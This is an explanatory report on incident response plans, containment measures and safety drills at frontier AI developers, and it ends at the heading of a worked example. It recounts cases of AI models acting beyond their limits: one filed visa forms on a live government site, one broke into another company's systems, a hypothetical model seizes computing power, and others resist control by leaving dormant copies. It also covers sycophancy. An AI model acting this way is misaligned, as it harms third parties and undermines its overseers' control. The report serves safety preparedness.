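# Safety drills and incident response plans at frontier AI developers, and the limits that confidentiality puts on outside scrutiny

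## What counts as an AI emergency and how organisations respond to one

An incident response plan sets out in writing how staff should detect an emergency, rate its severity, alert someone with the authority to act, contain the damage, and report and learn from what happened. A safety drill is a planned rehearsal of such an emergency that tests people, procedures or technical controls. Operators of aircraft, power stations and computer networks have used both for decades. More recently, governments and researchers have begun to ask the same of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

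The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), one of the first official guides to the subject, applies the word "frontier" to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The required level of capability therefore rises each year, and only a very small group of companies reaches it.

### Incidents and near misses

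An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI model causes, enables or comes close to causing serious harm, or escapes its intended limits. This definition includes near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Some bodies define incidents differently. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential danger. Experts and officials deliberated for over 18 months before settling on those terms, according to *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's own account of the work.

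Whether an event counts as an AI incident can depend on how the term is defined. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic asked a model under test to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems. The case is hard to call an incident under a definition that requires harm, but it clearly qualifies under one that covers a model acting outside its intended limits.

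Later that October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took the broader view. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) introduces the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the current US administration's name for AI of every kind. Such an incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which its operator limits the task or keeps humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An incident can meet this definition without causing harm.

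Anyone who sets up a reporting system has to decide how far a risk must materialize before it counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists this "level of risk materialization" as one of seven dimensions on which such systems differ. Others include who submits reports and whether they can stay anonymous. Legislators have written their own definitions of the events that developers must report. A count of "AI incidents" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

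An emergency can also arise during internal deployment, which is the use of a model, released or not, inside the company that built it. No customer is present to notice a fault, so outsiders usually depend on the company to tell them. In 2023 the UK government warned that merely developing a high-risk system can lead to harm if the system leaks, is stolen or causes damage in internal use. It asked developers to report incidents and near misses involving any AI system, "deployed or not".

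### Four kinds of emergency

Misuse of a released model is the most familiar case. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which users bypass a public model's safeguards and develop biological weapons with its help. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, gives the example of a state that runs offensive cyber operations through many accounts with one AI provider. The developer can close accounts, tighten filters or withdraw the model, but the victims are elsewhere and may not know AI was involved.

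A model can also act outside its limits during testing or internal use, without a malicious user. The visa applications were a mild example. A more serious one came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two years earlier, Wasil and colleagues had described a more extreme scenario, in which a developer hands much of its own research to a new model even though tests show that the model can find weaknesses in the software meant to contain it. The developer is unsure of its safeguards but goes ahead because it fears that a less careful competitor will do the same.

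The third emergency is theft of model weights, the numbers that are set during training and make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's account checks or monitoring, and can often remove its safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda by researchers at security companies, RAND and other institutes, warns that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes.

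Finally, an update may worsen a model's behaviour in a way that testing missed. Raunak and Cihon list sycophancy, which is flattery or agreement that can encourage a user's delusions or self-harm, as an AI malfunction. If an update introduces such a trait, the natural remedy is rollback, which means replacing the deployed model with an earlier version. The UK government advised developers to build the technical means for rapid rollback, decide in advance who must approve it, and consider "periodic dry runs".

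These emergencies overlap, since a thief may steal a model's weights in order to misuse it. Raunak and Cihon group them into two broader categories, attacks on an AI system and harms that result from its use or failure. The distinction matters in practice because NIST plans separate work on each. But an incident can fit both categories. If a model escapes a test and breaks into another company's computers, the incident is a malfunction for its developer and a cyberattack for the other company.

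### The response cycle

The usual routine for handling such events comes from computer security. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces NIST's guidance back to 1991, with a dedicated handbook from 2004 and revisions in 2012 and 2025. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), uses the definition in US federal law, under which an incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. A violation of law or security policy, or the imminent threat of one, also counts.

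The cycle has five steps: prepare, detect, contain, recover and learn. A company preparing for ransomware, where an intruder encrypts its files and demands payment, should decide in advance who may disconnect machines. It should also write playbooks, which are lists of concrete actions for particular scenarios. When an attack happens, its analysts have to pick it out from many ordinary events, such as logins and software updates, and confirm that it is an incident. The company then contains the attack by cutting off the infected machines and removing the intruder's access, and recovers by restoring files and services. Afterwards, staff look for the root cause and change the preparations accordingly.

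Other authorities have arrived at much the same sequence. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) describes the four phases that China's Emergency Response Law sets out and that a Chinese standards committee has adopted for generative AI.

| Step | NIST's 2012 guide | Nelson and colleagues, 2025 | NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026 | Chinese law, in Zhang and colleagues |
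|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | Prepare | Prevention and preparedness |
| Detect | Detection and analysis | Detect | Detect | Monitoring and early warning |
| Contain | Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond | Respond | Response and rescue |
| Recover | Containment, eradication and recovery | Recover | Recover | Recovery and reconstruction |
| Learn | Post-incident activity | Improvement, at every stage | No separate stage | No separate phase |
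| Report | No separate phase | Within Respond and Recover | Report | No separate phase |

The 2025 edition differs from its predecessor in two ways that matter for AI. First, it advises organisations to share lessons as they find them instead of waiting until recovery is over. Nelson and colleagues explain that in 2012 incidents were fairly rare and a team could usually finish with one in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. Second, the new edition drops detailed instructions on how to respond, because the details change too often and vary too much between organisations for one static publication. It sets out the outcomes an organisation should reach and leaves the method to the organisation's own procedures. An outsider who wants to know how a particular company would respond has to see those procedures.

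### Where AI incidents fit the cycle badly

The security model is built around attackers, and every example of an incident that Nelson and colleagues give begins with one. But Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 were unintentional. That sample comes from press coverage and predates today's chatbots and agents, and companies may keep attacks quiet, so the true share of unintentional incidents could well be lower. Even so, a plan built only around intruders would be inadequate unless that share were very much lower.

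The cause of a failure is also harder to remove from an AI model than from a conventional program, where engineers can usually find the faulty code and patch it. A model's behaviour is spread across its weights, so engineers cannot trace it to a line of code. The UK government noted that it can be unclear how to fix a known weakness in a model, which is also a reason for caution about publicising the weakness. Developers can retrain the model, filter its outputs or restrict what it may do. Rolling back to an older version works only if that version lacks the fault, and it may have the same fault if both versions were trained with the method that caused it.

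In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers the extreme case of an AI system that has been working against human control. Such a system may have left dormant copies elsewhere, in which case lifting the containment would restart the incident. Gruetzemacher therefore calls for a separate step, "threat neutralization", before recovery begins. The paper's scenarios are catastrophic and hypothetical, but NIST, NSA and CISA similarly ask developers, on a small scale, to verify and strengthen containment before they let an agent resume work.

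Harm is also harder to detect when it is spread thinly over many users. A break-in leaves traces on particular machines, but a model that has become slightly too agreeable may do damage in a tiny fraction of its conversations, most of which look normal when read one at a time. The UK government recommended combining automated and human review, since automated checks miss complex problems and people cannot read everything. Someone still has to decide when a statistical drift becomes an incident, and a plan written for break-ins offers little help with that.

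A company that serves a model from its own computers can change it or switch it off, but it cannot recall weights that it has published or that a thief has copied. In those cases containment must happen before release, which is why the UK government advised developers to deploy models in small-scale or reversible ways first.

The cycle still has some use for AI incidents. Gekker and colleagues accept that established practice already covers some of them, such as data leaks and privacy breaches, and the agencies' 2026 practices build explicitly on NIST's cybersecurity guidance. The order of the steps is workable, but the cycle is weakest on what staff should do at the "contain" and "recover" steps.

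### How the idea reached AI policy

The UK government compiled its 2023 guide for the AI Safety Summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November that year. The guide lists possible practices and requires none of them. It covers incident response only briefly, with a short recommendation to write a plan and train responders, and a passage on rollback. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues urged the US government to prepare plans for specific AI scenarios and to hold regular drills, so that weaknesses would show up before a real crisis.

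China issued official guidance before the United States did. According to Zhang and colleagues, China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and guidelines issued that September set four levels of severity for incidents in generative AI services. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave NIST the task of helping to bring AI into existing response standards. By then, researchers were drafting plans for a loss of control over AI, but in 2026 Gruetzemacher still found very little work on what to do after control is lost.

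Gekker and colleagues published their agenda in July 2026, drawing on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Participants ranked response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among priorities in AI security, but outside the top ten for importance. The agenda concludes that existing response models "are not tailored to the unique risks of frontier AI". Organisations lack clear ways to detect, attribute or remedy model theft, tampering with models, manipulated inputs and misalignment incidents (cases where a model pursues something its developer did not intend). The agenda calls for exercises that simulate such events and for organisations to test playbooks before adopting them.

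That conclusion is expert judgement; the authors did not audit any company's plans. Some disclose that they work for or own firms that sell AI security services, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether those interests had shaped the recommendations. Others without that stake have reached similar views. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists updates to the cybersecurity guidelines and new resources for model developers among the work still to do.

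### What a developer can disclose

A company's readiness depends on four things, and it can publish any one of them while keeping the others confidential.

The existence of an incident response plan is the easiest fact about it to disclose and the least informative. In *Thought for the week*, a lawyer's opinion piece, Hengesbaugh (2026) observes that many organisations have tested their cyber response plans, but not many have updated them for AI. An organisation can therefore truthfully say it has an incident response plan even if the plan never mentions a misbehaving model.

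An incident response plan sets out who may shut a model down, what evidence triggers the decision and how quickly staff must act. Publishing these details may help an attacker. The UK government suggested that developers describe how they will respond to future incidents, unless the description would let bad actors get around the safety measures.

Drill findings help show whether staff can carry out the plan. A procedure that looks sound on paper may fail because the person with authority is asleep or the rollback takes six hours longer than anyone assumed. The findings also reveal weaknesses, some of which the company may not yet have fixed.

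The record of real incidents comes closest to showing how a developer performs under pressure, but it is hard to interpret on its own. A developer may have few incidents on record because its safeguards are good, its detection is poor, it defines "incident" narrowly or it has been lucky. The UK government proposed that developers give the authorities a detailed account of each incident and near miss, including how they could have avoided it, and that the public might receive a version without the sensitive details. A developer can do all of that, as Anthropic did in part with the visa forms, without disclosing the procedure its staff were meant to follow.

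## What an incident response plan for an AI developer contains

Developers publish little of their response procedures, but outside researchers have described what these should contain. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) introduced the term "deployment corrections" for the restrictions a developer can place on a released model that turns out to be dangerous. Their paper, *Deployment corrections*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, takes its outline from NIST's 2012 guide to computer security incidents. At the time, they found very little public work on what a developer should do after a dangerous model has reached its users.

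### From warning to decision

A plan first lists where warnings may come from. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automated monitoring of what users ask and what the model answers, repeated testing after release, reports from users and outside researchers, news coverage and public incident databases. A developer needs several of these sources because its own monitoring will miss some problems. In one of their invented scenarios, journalists discover that an opposition movement is using AI agents to destabilise a small country's government.

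Staff then sort, or triage, the warnings. An alert may point to a real incident, to harmless activity that resembles one (such as an authorised security test) or to nothing at all. If the trigger is too sensitive, analysts get so many false alarms that they stop treating alerts as urgent, and if it is not sensitive enough, they miss real emergencies. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering some answers, and a high threshold for withdrawing a model.

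Severity levels, for instance from low to critical, determine how fast staff must act and how far up the company a warning should go. They work best when the plan ties them to evidence that staff can recognise. In the paper's example, proof that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen triggers an emergency meeting. After the meeting, only safety-critical customers keep the model, and everyone else moves to the previous generation until engineers fix the problem. A plan can't include such specific triggers for unforeseen dangers, so it also needs general severity levels and temporary restrictions that staff can apply while they investigate.

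One person or team should be in charge of the response. O'Brien and colleagues propose giving this job to a security operations centre, which typically monitors a company's systems around the clock, but they accept that a company might choose its trust and safety staff instead. The plan should also name the engineers, lawyers, communications staff and outside specialists who will help, and specify who makes which decisions.

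A company can let software restrict or stop a model when people would be too slow, as in 2012, when a fault in trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. It can also give many employees that power, as Toyota did with a cord that any worker on the production line could pull to halt it. If the company reserves the power for executives, the plan must specify who decides when they can't be reached.

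O'Brien and colleagues do not recommend a particular division of authority, but one of their scenarios shows why it matters. At 1 a.m. about 15% of a model's answers are unrelated to what users asked, and the share doubles within the hour. One copy of the model, which a user has told to develop a universal antiviral drug, is hijacking requests meant for other copies in order to gain computing power. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. analysts have concluded that the system has been hacked, but they do not yet know that the model did it. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader shuts the model down without them, as the playbook allows.

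The scenario's ending is invented, so it is no evidence that real teams would cope as well. But it does show that a plan requiring a confirmed cause or an executive's signature before anyone could stop the model would have left it running until morning.

### Containment measures

O'Brien and colleagues sort deployment corrections into five groups: restrictions on users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on its capabilities or features, limits on what customers may use it for, and shutdown. They treat rollback mainly as a fallback for customers who would otherwise lose service, but a developer can also use it on its own.

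The paper gives almost no timings, so most of the speeds below are rough estimates based on what staff would have to change. The 12-hour figure for rollback comes from the Chinese developer Z.ai's survey answer, printed in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the non-profit Future of Life Institute's assessment of AI companies.

| Measure | Likely speed | Cost to users | When it fails |
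|---|---|---|---|
| Block particular users | Minutes, once staff have identified the account | Only blocked users lose access, but some may be innocent | The user opens another account or reaches the model through another company's app |
| Admit only approved users | Minutes if a list exists, much longer if staff must draw one up | Everyone else loses access | An attacker takes over an approved account |
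| Limit the number of requests | Minutes | Heavy users and automated tools stall | A single answer is enough to cause the harm |
| Filter answers or switch off features | Minutes to hours, but days or weeks if engineers must retrain the model | Some legitimate work becomes impossible | Users disguise their requests to get past the filter |
| Ban high-stakes uses | Days or longer, because customers have to comply | Customers in those fields need a substitute | The developer cannot see what customers use the model for |
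| Roll back to an earlier version | Hours; Z.ai reports a limit of 12 | Users lose improvements, and some applications may break | The earlier version has the same fault |
| Shut the model down | Minutes to hours | Every application that depends on the model stops | Copies are running elsewhere |

Staff can combine these measures, and may have to move from a mild one to a severe one as an incident develops. In another of the paper's scenarios, one company's model leaks, and people use it to write prompts that get past a rival's filters. The rival first cuts off the users it catches. When it cannot fix the weaknesses fast enough, it considers limiting the model to approved customers, but decides that attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model completely.

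Shutdown is the surest of these measures while the developer holds every copy of the model, but managers also have the most reason to delay it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, in both cases before other businesses had come to depend on them. Suddenly withdrawing a widely used model, by contrast, can break customers' products, and some of those customers may be emergency services or energy companies. Customers may also move to a less cautious competitor. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to agree on fallbacks with such customers in advance and to include the right to restrict a model in their contracts. Having milder measures ready also makes it easier to act early, while the evidence is still uncertain.

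### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and restored an earlier version. In its survey answer to the Future of Life Institute, the company cited this as a successful use of its ability to "rapidly roll back model deployments globally".

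Rollback suited the case because the fault came with the update and was less severe in the earlier version. OpenAI also controlled the computers that ran the model, and users still had a working chatbot afterwards. The other measures would have suited the case poorly. There was no malicious user to block, and a limit on requests would only have reduced the number of flattering answers. A filter would have had to distinguish flattery from ordinary politeness, which is difficult in a single reply.

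The rollback could not undo conversations that had already taken place, and OpenAI still had to work out why the update had passed its tests. "Successful" is also the company's own description. The case is good evidence that OpenAI can replace a faulty version across its whole service, but weaker evidence about emergencies like the antiviral scenario, where the damage grows by the hour and the earlier version might behave the same way.

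### Notification, repair and follow-up

While some staff contain the incident, others have to tell people about it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers immediately alert the relevant government agencies and other developers whose models might share the fault. Safety-critical customers come next, since they may need to switch to a backup system or human operators. Ordinary users can learn of the problem from an email or a public notice. The law sets deadlines for some reports to the authorities.

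Containment stops the harm from spreading but leaves its cause in place. Blocking an account, for example, does not stop the model from helping the next person who asks for a pathogen design. Engineers may have to retrain the model, then check that this fixed the problem without creating new ones. O'Brien and colleagues set an extremely high bar for redeploying a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, and would like outside auditors and testers to take part in the decision. They also warn that contracts guaranteeing a minimum level of service could push a developer to bring a dangerous model back too soon, and suggest exceptions for emergencies.

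The review afterwards should establish the root cause of the incident and why the company's earlier risk assessment missed it. The findings may require action well beyond the model involved. In the antiviral scenario, the developer cancels planned training runs and keeps its older models offline until it knows whether they would also seize computing power. It then presses other companies to keep comparable models off the internet. This step depends on the goodwill of competitors, who stand to gain customers from the shutdown.

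### OpenAI's plan as publicly described

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to show how it complies with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. Section 2.6 outlines the company's internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan in about two pages. A separate plan covers cybersecurity incidents.

OpenAI's sequence is close to the one O'Brien and colleagues recommend. Warnings may come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff follow the plan's procedures to decide whether an event counts as an AI safety incident, determine its severity and notify the right internal teams. Response teams then investigate the root cause, scope and impact, and contain the incident if necessary. After the investigation, OpenAI works on longer-term fixes and "may also conduct a retrospective if needed". It also checks whether it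 must legally report the incident and whether it should contact anyone else.

An outsider could not use this description to predict what OpenAI would do in a given emergency, because it leaves out:

- the severity levels, and what places an incident in each of them;
- how quickly staff must assess, escalate and contain an incident;
- who leads the response, and who may restrict or stop a model;
- which containment measures staff can use, and what evidence justifies each one;
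- when OpenAI will tell affected customers;
- which incidents require a retrospective;
- whether staff rehearse the plan.

The internal plan may well contain all of this. In its survey answer to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI mentioned escalation thresholds, response leads and staff on call, but did not say what the thresholds were or who held the authority. OpenAI may have sound security reasons to withhold some details, but they hardly explain why the framework does not identify anyone who may order a shutdown, since a job title would give an attacker little help. The framework does list the officers and groups who may propose changes to the document, among them the head of preparedness and the general counsel.

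The framework's numbers and tiers classify potential risks and model capabilities, not the severity of an incident already under way. OpenAI counts a risk as "systemic" if, for example, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Its three tiers for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control rank what a model can do, but a highly capable model can still be involved in a trivial incident.

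### How other developers' frameworks compare

The other leading developers describe incident response in less detail, or in places where a reader might not look for it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve developers with published safety policies, including Meta and xAI, in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies mostly cover what a developer does before release: which capabilities would make a model dangerous, how to test for them, and which safeguards to add.

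Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is typical. Version 3.1, dated 17 April, was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. The framework uses "response plan" to mean the preparations that Google makes when tests suggest that a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability. It mentions actual incidents only in passing. Google DeepMind writes that it tries to learn from its monitoring of released models, including from the "detection, mitigation, response and/or reporting of incidents". The framework lists round-the-clock incident response as one possible security measure and "escalation procedures" as part of internal governance, but it does not describe the steps of a response or say who would lead one. Google DeepMind does aim to share information with governments if a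 model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but that commitment concerns a model's abilities and could apply when no incident has occurred.

In December 2025, Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for California's law, and said that it covers how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic also has a better-known voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The table of contents of version 3.1, from April 2026, includes risk reports, external review and governance but has no heading for incident response. The text may still cover the subject, and Anthropic has revised the policy three times since. It lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, as current.

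There is less public evidence about Meta and xAI, and it is older. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no information on a serious-incident reporting framework at either company, and no commitment from either to notify governments when a model crosses a danger threshold. Meta had signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with other developers, but the institute found no public sign that xAI systematically shared incident data with the industry.

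Meta and xAI may have incident response plans despite these findings. The institute looked at reporting, and a company can have a detailed containment procedure without publishing whom it would notify. The institute also found no incident reporting framework at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since published frameworks that cover incident response. Meta and xAI may have done the same.

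Vague thresholds are a problem throughout the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every developer it assessed a score below 25% for defining the risks they would tolerate, because the frameworks often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. For loss of control, developers typically described open research directions instead of safeguards. The assessment predates the current OpenAI and Google DeepMind documents, but Google DeepMind still defines its critical levels by harm "at severe scale" and gives no figure. If an incident response plan used the same language, the analyst on duty would have to decide alone what counts as severe.

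A fuller public account is possible in principle. METR (2025) has drafted an example safety framework for developers to adapt, with a separate heading for "Serious incident response readiness."

### Internal models and open weights

Most of these plans and measures assume that a developer serves its model to customers from computers it controls. They work less well for a model that has no customers, and hardly apply once someone else has a copy of the model.

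Staff can contain an internal model without cutting off customers, because its users are employees and other software. They can withdraw its credentials, disconnect its tools or stop its work. But this disrupts the company's own research, and the managers who decide whether to stop the model may be the ones whose projects would suffer. The model may also be part of the system that is supposed to contain it. Google DeepMind gives "building internal security infrastructure" as an example of a high-risk internal use. If a model misbehaved in that role, responders might have to investigate it with tools it had helped to write.

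The published frameworks only partly cover internal models. OpenAI applies the risk assessment and mitigation in its framework to released models and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get around human oversight. It describes its incident response plan as broad in scope, so the plan may cover more internal models than the framework does. Google DeepMind requires a review before high-risk internal use of models that pass its thresholds for AI research ability, or for stealth and awareness of their own situation. For models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, it requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. These checks govern whether to start using a model and do not cover how staff would stop one that was already running.

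The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can publish a corrected version and warn people, but, as with stolen weights, it cannot recall the copies already in circulation. O'Brien and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their framework because its restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". A model that has copied itself to outside computers poses the same problem. Even a business partner that lawfully holds a copy could keep running it unless its contract requires it to follow the developer's decisions.

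Cloud companies may be able to stop a harmful model when its developer cannot. Large models need a lot of computing power, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large-scale AI services run in data centres owned by cloud providers. A provider could help trace the model to the customer running it and then cut that customer off. To do this quickly, the provider would need a line of contact with governments and a procedure agreed with developers, and investigators might still need forensic work to find the right data centre. This approach is least useful against models small enough to run on their owners' hardware.

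## What a safety drill is and how one is run

A safety drill lets a company check the assumptions in its incident response plan before it depends on them. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 safeguards, including drills for foreseeable, fast-moving emergencies.

Several of the experts were unsure how to define drills for AI, and thought drills suited sudden emergencies better than slow harms. But a company can rehearse deciding when a gradual change, such as a model becoming more flattering, has become an incident. It can give staff a month of invented monitoring data and see whether anyone reports the change.

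### How drills differ from other tests

A drill tests an organisation by checking whether its staff notice a problem, pass it on and stop it as the plan requires. Developers already run tests that resemble drills but examine other things. In red-teaming, people attack a model or its safeguards to find a way through. In a capability evaluation, they give the model tasks to measure what it can do, such as finding security flaws in software. In policy wargaming, officials or executives respond to an imagined crisis to explore which strategies might work.

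The same event can serve as both a red-team exercise and a safety drill. Suppose a red team completes its work by getting a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. If the company then leaves the alert for the staff on duty and times how long they take to block the account, it is also running a drill.

An unannounced test of a training run is harder to classify. Testers feed false readings into the monitoring system at night, so that a model in training appears to be copying its weights to an outside computer, and wait to see whether the staff on call stop the run. This is a drill, even though the participants take it for an emergency, because nobody attacks the model or measures its abilities. O'Brien and colleagues want staff to be able to trigger restrictions by hand when the evidence falls short of a preset threshold, and ambiguous readings would test whether staff use that power.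 The testers must also decide whether to let the stop command take effect. Intercepting it saves computing time but leaves the switch itself untested.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) uses "drill" more loosely. It proposes that investigators secretly insert mistakes into the AI advice that staff receive, and staff pass if they reject the faulty advice. This tests a skill that responders would need if they used AI tools to investigate an incident, but it doesn't rehearse an emergency plan.

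Companies also use "exercise" for activities that are not drills. One developer promises "periodic threat modelling exercises" in its framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes. These are workshops in which experts think of new ways a model could cause a catastrophe. The workshops can supply scenarios for a drill, but participants don't practise a response.

### From tabletop to live drill

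Two American handbooks describe the main types of exercise, though neither deals with frontier AI. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) covers disasters of all kinds and is written for governments, businesses and charities. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for NIST, covers failures of computer systems.

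HSEEP divides seven types of exercise into two groups: those in which participants talk (seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games) and those in which they act (drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises). The manual uses "drill" only for a test of a single operation, which is narrower than the usual meaning in AI policy. The table applies HSEEP's types to an AI developer. The limits in the last column follow from what participants do in each type of exercise.

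| Type | What a developer might do | What it can test | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar or workshop | Explain the plan to new staff, or draft it with them | Whether people understand the plan | Whether they can carry it out |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through a theft of model weights | Gaps in the plan and confusion over roles | Speed, equipment and whether people are reachable |
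| Game | Let one team play the thief and another the company | How each side's decisions affect the other | Whether the technical controls work |
| Single-function drill | Phone everyone on the emergency contact list | Whether one step works, and how fast | How the steps fit together |
| Functional exercise | Run the response on a copy of the service | Coordination and decisions under time pressure | Whether the live service behaves like the copy |
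| Full-scale exercise | Roll back a live model, with cloud providers and officials taking part | The whole response, including outside partners | Emergencies unlike the scenario |

A tabletop exercise needs little more than a room, a facilitator who presents the scenario and asks questions, and someone to take notes. Grance and colleagues allow two to eight hours for the discussion and at least a month for planning. They recommend that senior managers and operational staff hold separate exercises before a joint one, because their responsibilities differ. A company's security tabletop often costs more than $50,000, according to *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (2024).

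Functional exercises happen in real time, but participants usually only simulate the movement of people and equipment, according to *Exercise Descriptions*, a summary by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. An AI developer has few vehicles or supplies to move, so it would instead simulate the change to the live model, which may be the step most likely to go wrong.

Grance and colleagues distinguish exercises from "tests", which use a company's operational systems where possible and have measurable results. Testers might cut the power to a system, or time how long a chain of emergency phone calls takes to reach everyone. Because a test can disrupt real work, their guide allows testers to use a copy of the system if they doubt the test will succeed. It also recommends that any member of the test team be able to stop the test immediately.

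A live drill, in which staff carry out the response on real or realistic systems, can itself cause an incident. Hunter and colleagues would base how realistic the exercise is on how confident the investigators are that they can end it before it does serious harm. For nuclear command and control, they rule out live exercises and accept only a dedicated training environment. AI developers must also decide how realistic to make a drill, though on a smaller scale. A company might, for example, roll back a live model for only a small share of users at a quiet hour.

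*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US government fund expert teams to try to tamper with AI systems at frontier companies. It suggests that attacks on training runs target test infrastructure, because tampering with a real run could irreversibly corrupt the model and waste millions of dollars' worth of computing. The paper concedes that test infrastructure may not be realistic enough.

Companies must also decide how much to tell participants. Grance and colleagues recommend notifying them well in advance and warning anyone else the test might affect. This is safer, but people who expect an alarm at 10 a.m. will be at their desks, and in a real emergency they may not be. Hunter and colleagues find unannounced exercises more accurate, and compare them to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees. They also warn that staff could become anxious if they might be tricked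 at any moment. One compromise they suggest is for a manager to choose the time secretly, so that the exercise does not coincide with a real emergency.

Some proposals would extend drills beyond a single company. *Taking control* (2023) envisaged an international body with a "kill switch" that could halt AI development and deployment. Regulators would periodically carry out their emergency response in a real-world setting, partly to check that they could quickly reach developers and the companies that supply computing power.

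### Designing the exercise

Planners begin with an objective that the participants could fail to meet. In an example from HSEEP, a city's staff must receive, write and send a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of hearing of it. An AI developer might require its on-call team to restore the previous version of a model within an hour. "Test our readiness" would be a poor objective because almost any result would satisfy it.

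The scenario comes next. It should be plausible but hard enough that participants might not meet the objective. It need not be elaborate, and Grance and colleagues warn that participants often spend their time picking apart a long, detailed scenario.

Once the exercise starts, controllers give participants new information at set times. Planners call each item an "inject" and keep a master list that records when it arrives, who supposedly sent it, who receives it and what that person should do. In one of Grance and colleagues' examples, participants learn that the vehicle carrying their backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will be three hours late. In an AI drill, a journalist might call 20 minutes after the first alert, and engineers might discover half an hour later that the earlier model has the same fault. HSEEP also provides for spare injects, which controllers can use to prompt participants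 again if nobody takes an expected step, so that the exercise can continue. Observers should still record the missed step, or the results will overstate how well the team performed.

Observers need to know the subject well enough to recognise a mistake. They record who decided what, and when, on forms that planners base on the exercise's objectives. The forms include pass criteria, which in HSEEP consist of a task, its size and a time limit. For example, a developer could require staff to block 500 linked accounts within 30 minutes. Planners should set these figures before the exercise, because afterwards it is tempting to decide that whatever happened was good enough.

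Participants discuss what went well and badly as soon as the exercise ends, while they still remember it. The evaluators then write an after-action report, in which they compare what people did with what the plan required and look for the root cause of each difference. For example, an engineer might have called the wrong manager because nobody updates the contact list when managers change jobs. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar practice for real incidents, the "blameless postmortem", in which failures are investigated without seeking to punish anyone. Staff who fear punishment have reason to hide the mistakes that the report should record. If a test reveals a critical weakness, Grance and colleagues say the director should tell management at once instead of waiting for the report.

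Every fix needs an owner, a deadline and a repeat test. The HSEEP manual's example of a good corrective action shows why the repeat test is needed. After an exercise reveals confusion among the agencies that respond to chemical spills, the city commits to holding a seminar on their roles and sets dates for planning it. The city could hold the seminar on time and leave the agencies as confused as before. Elsewhere, the manual asks organisations to validate their fixes, which here would mean running another spill exercise with the agencies.

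### A worked example

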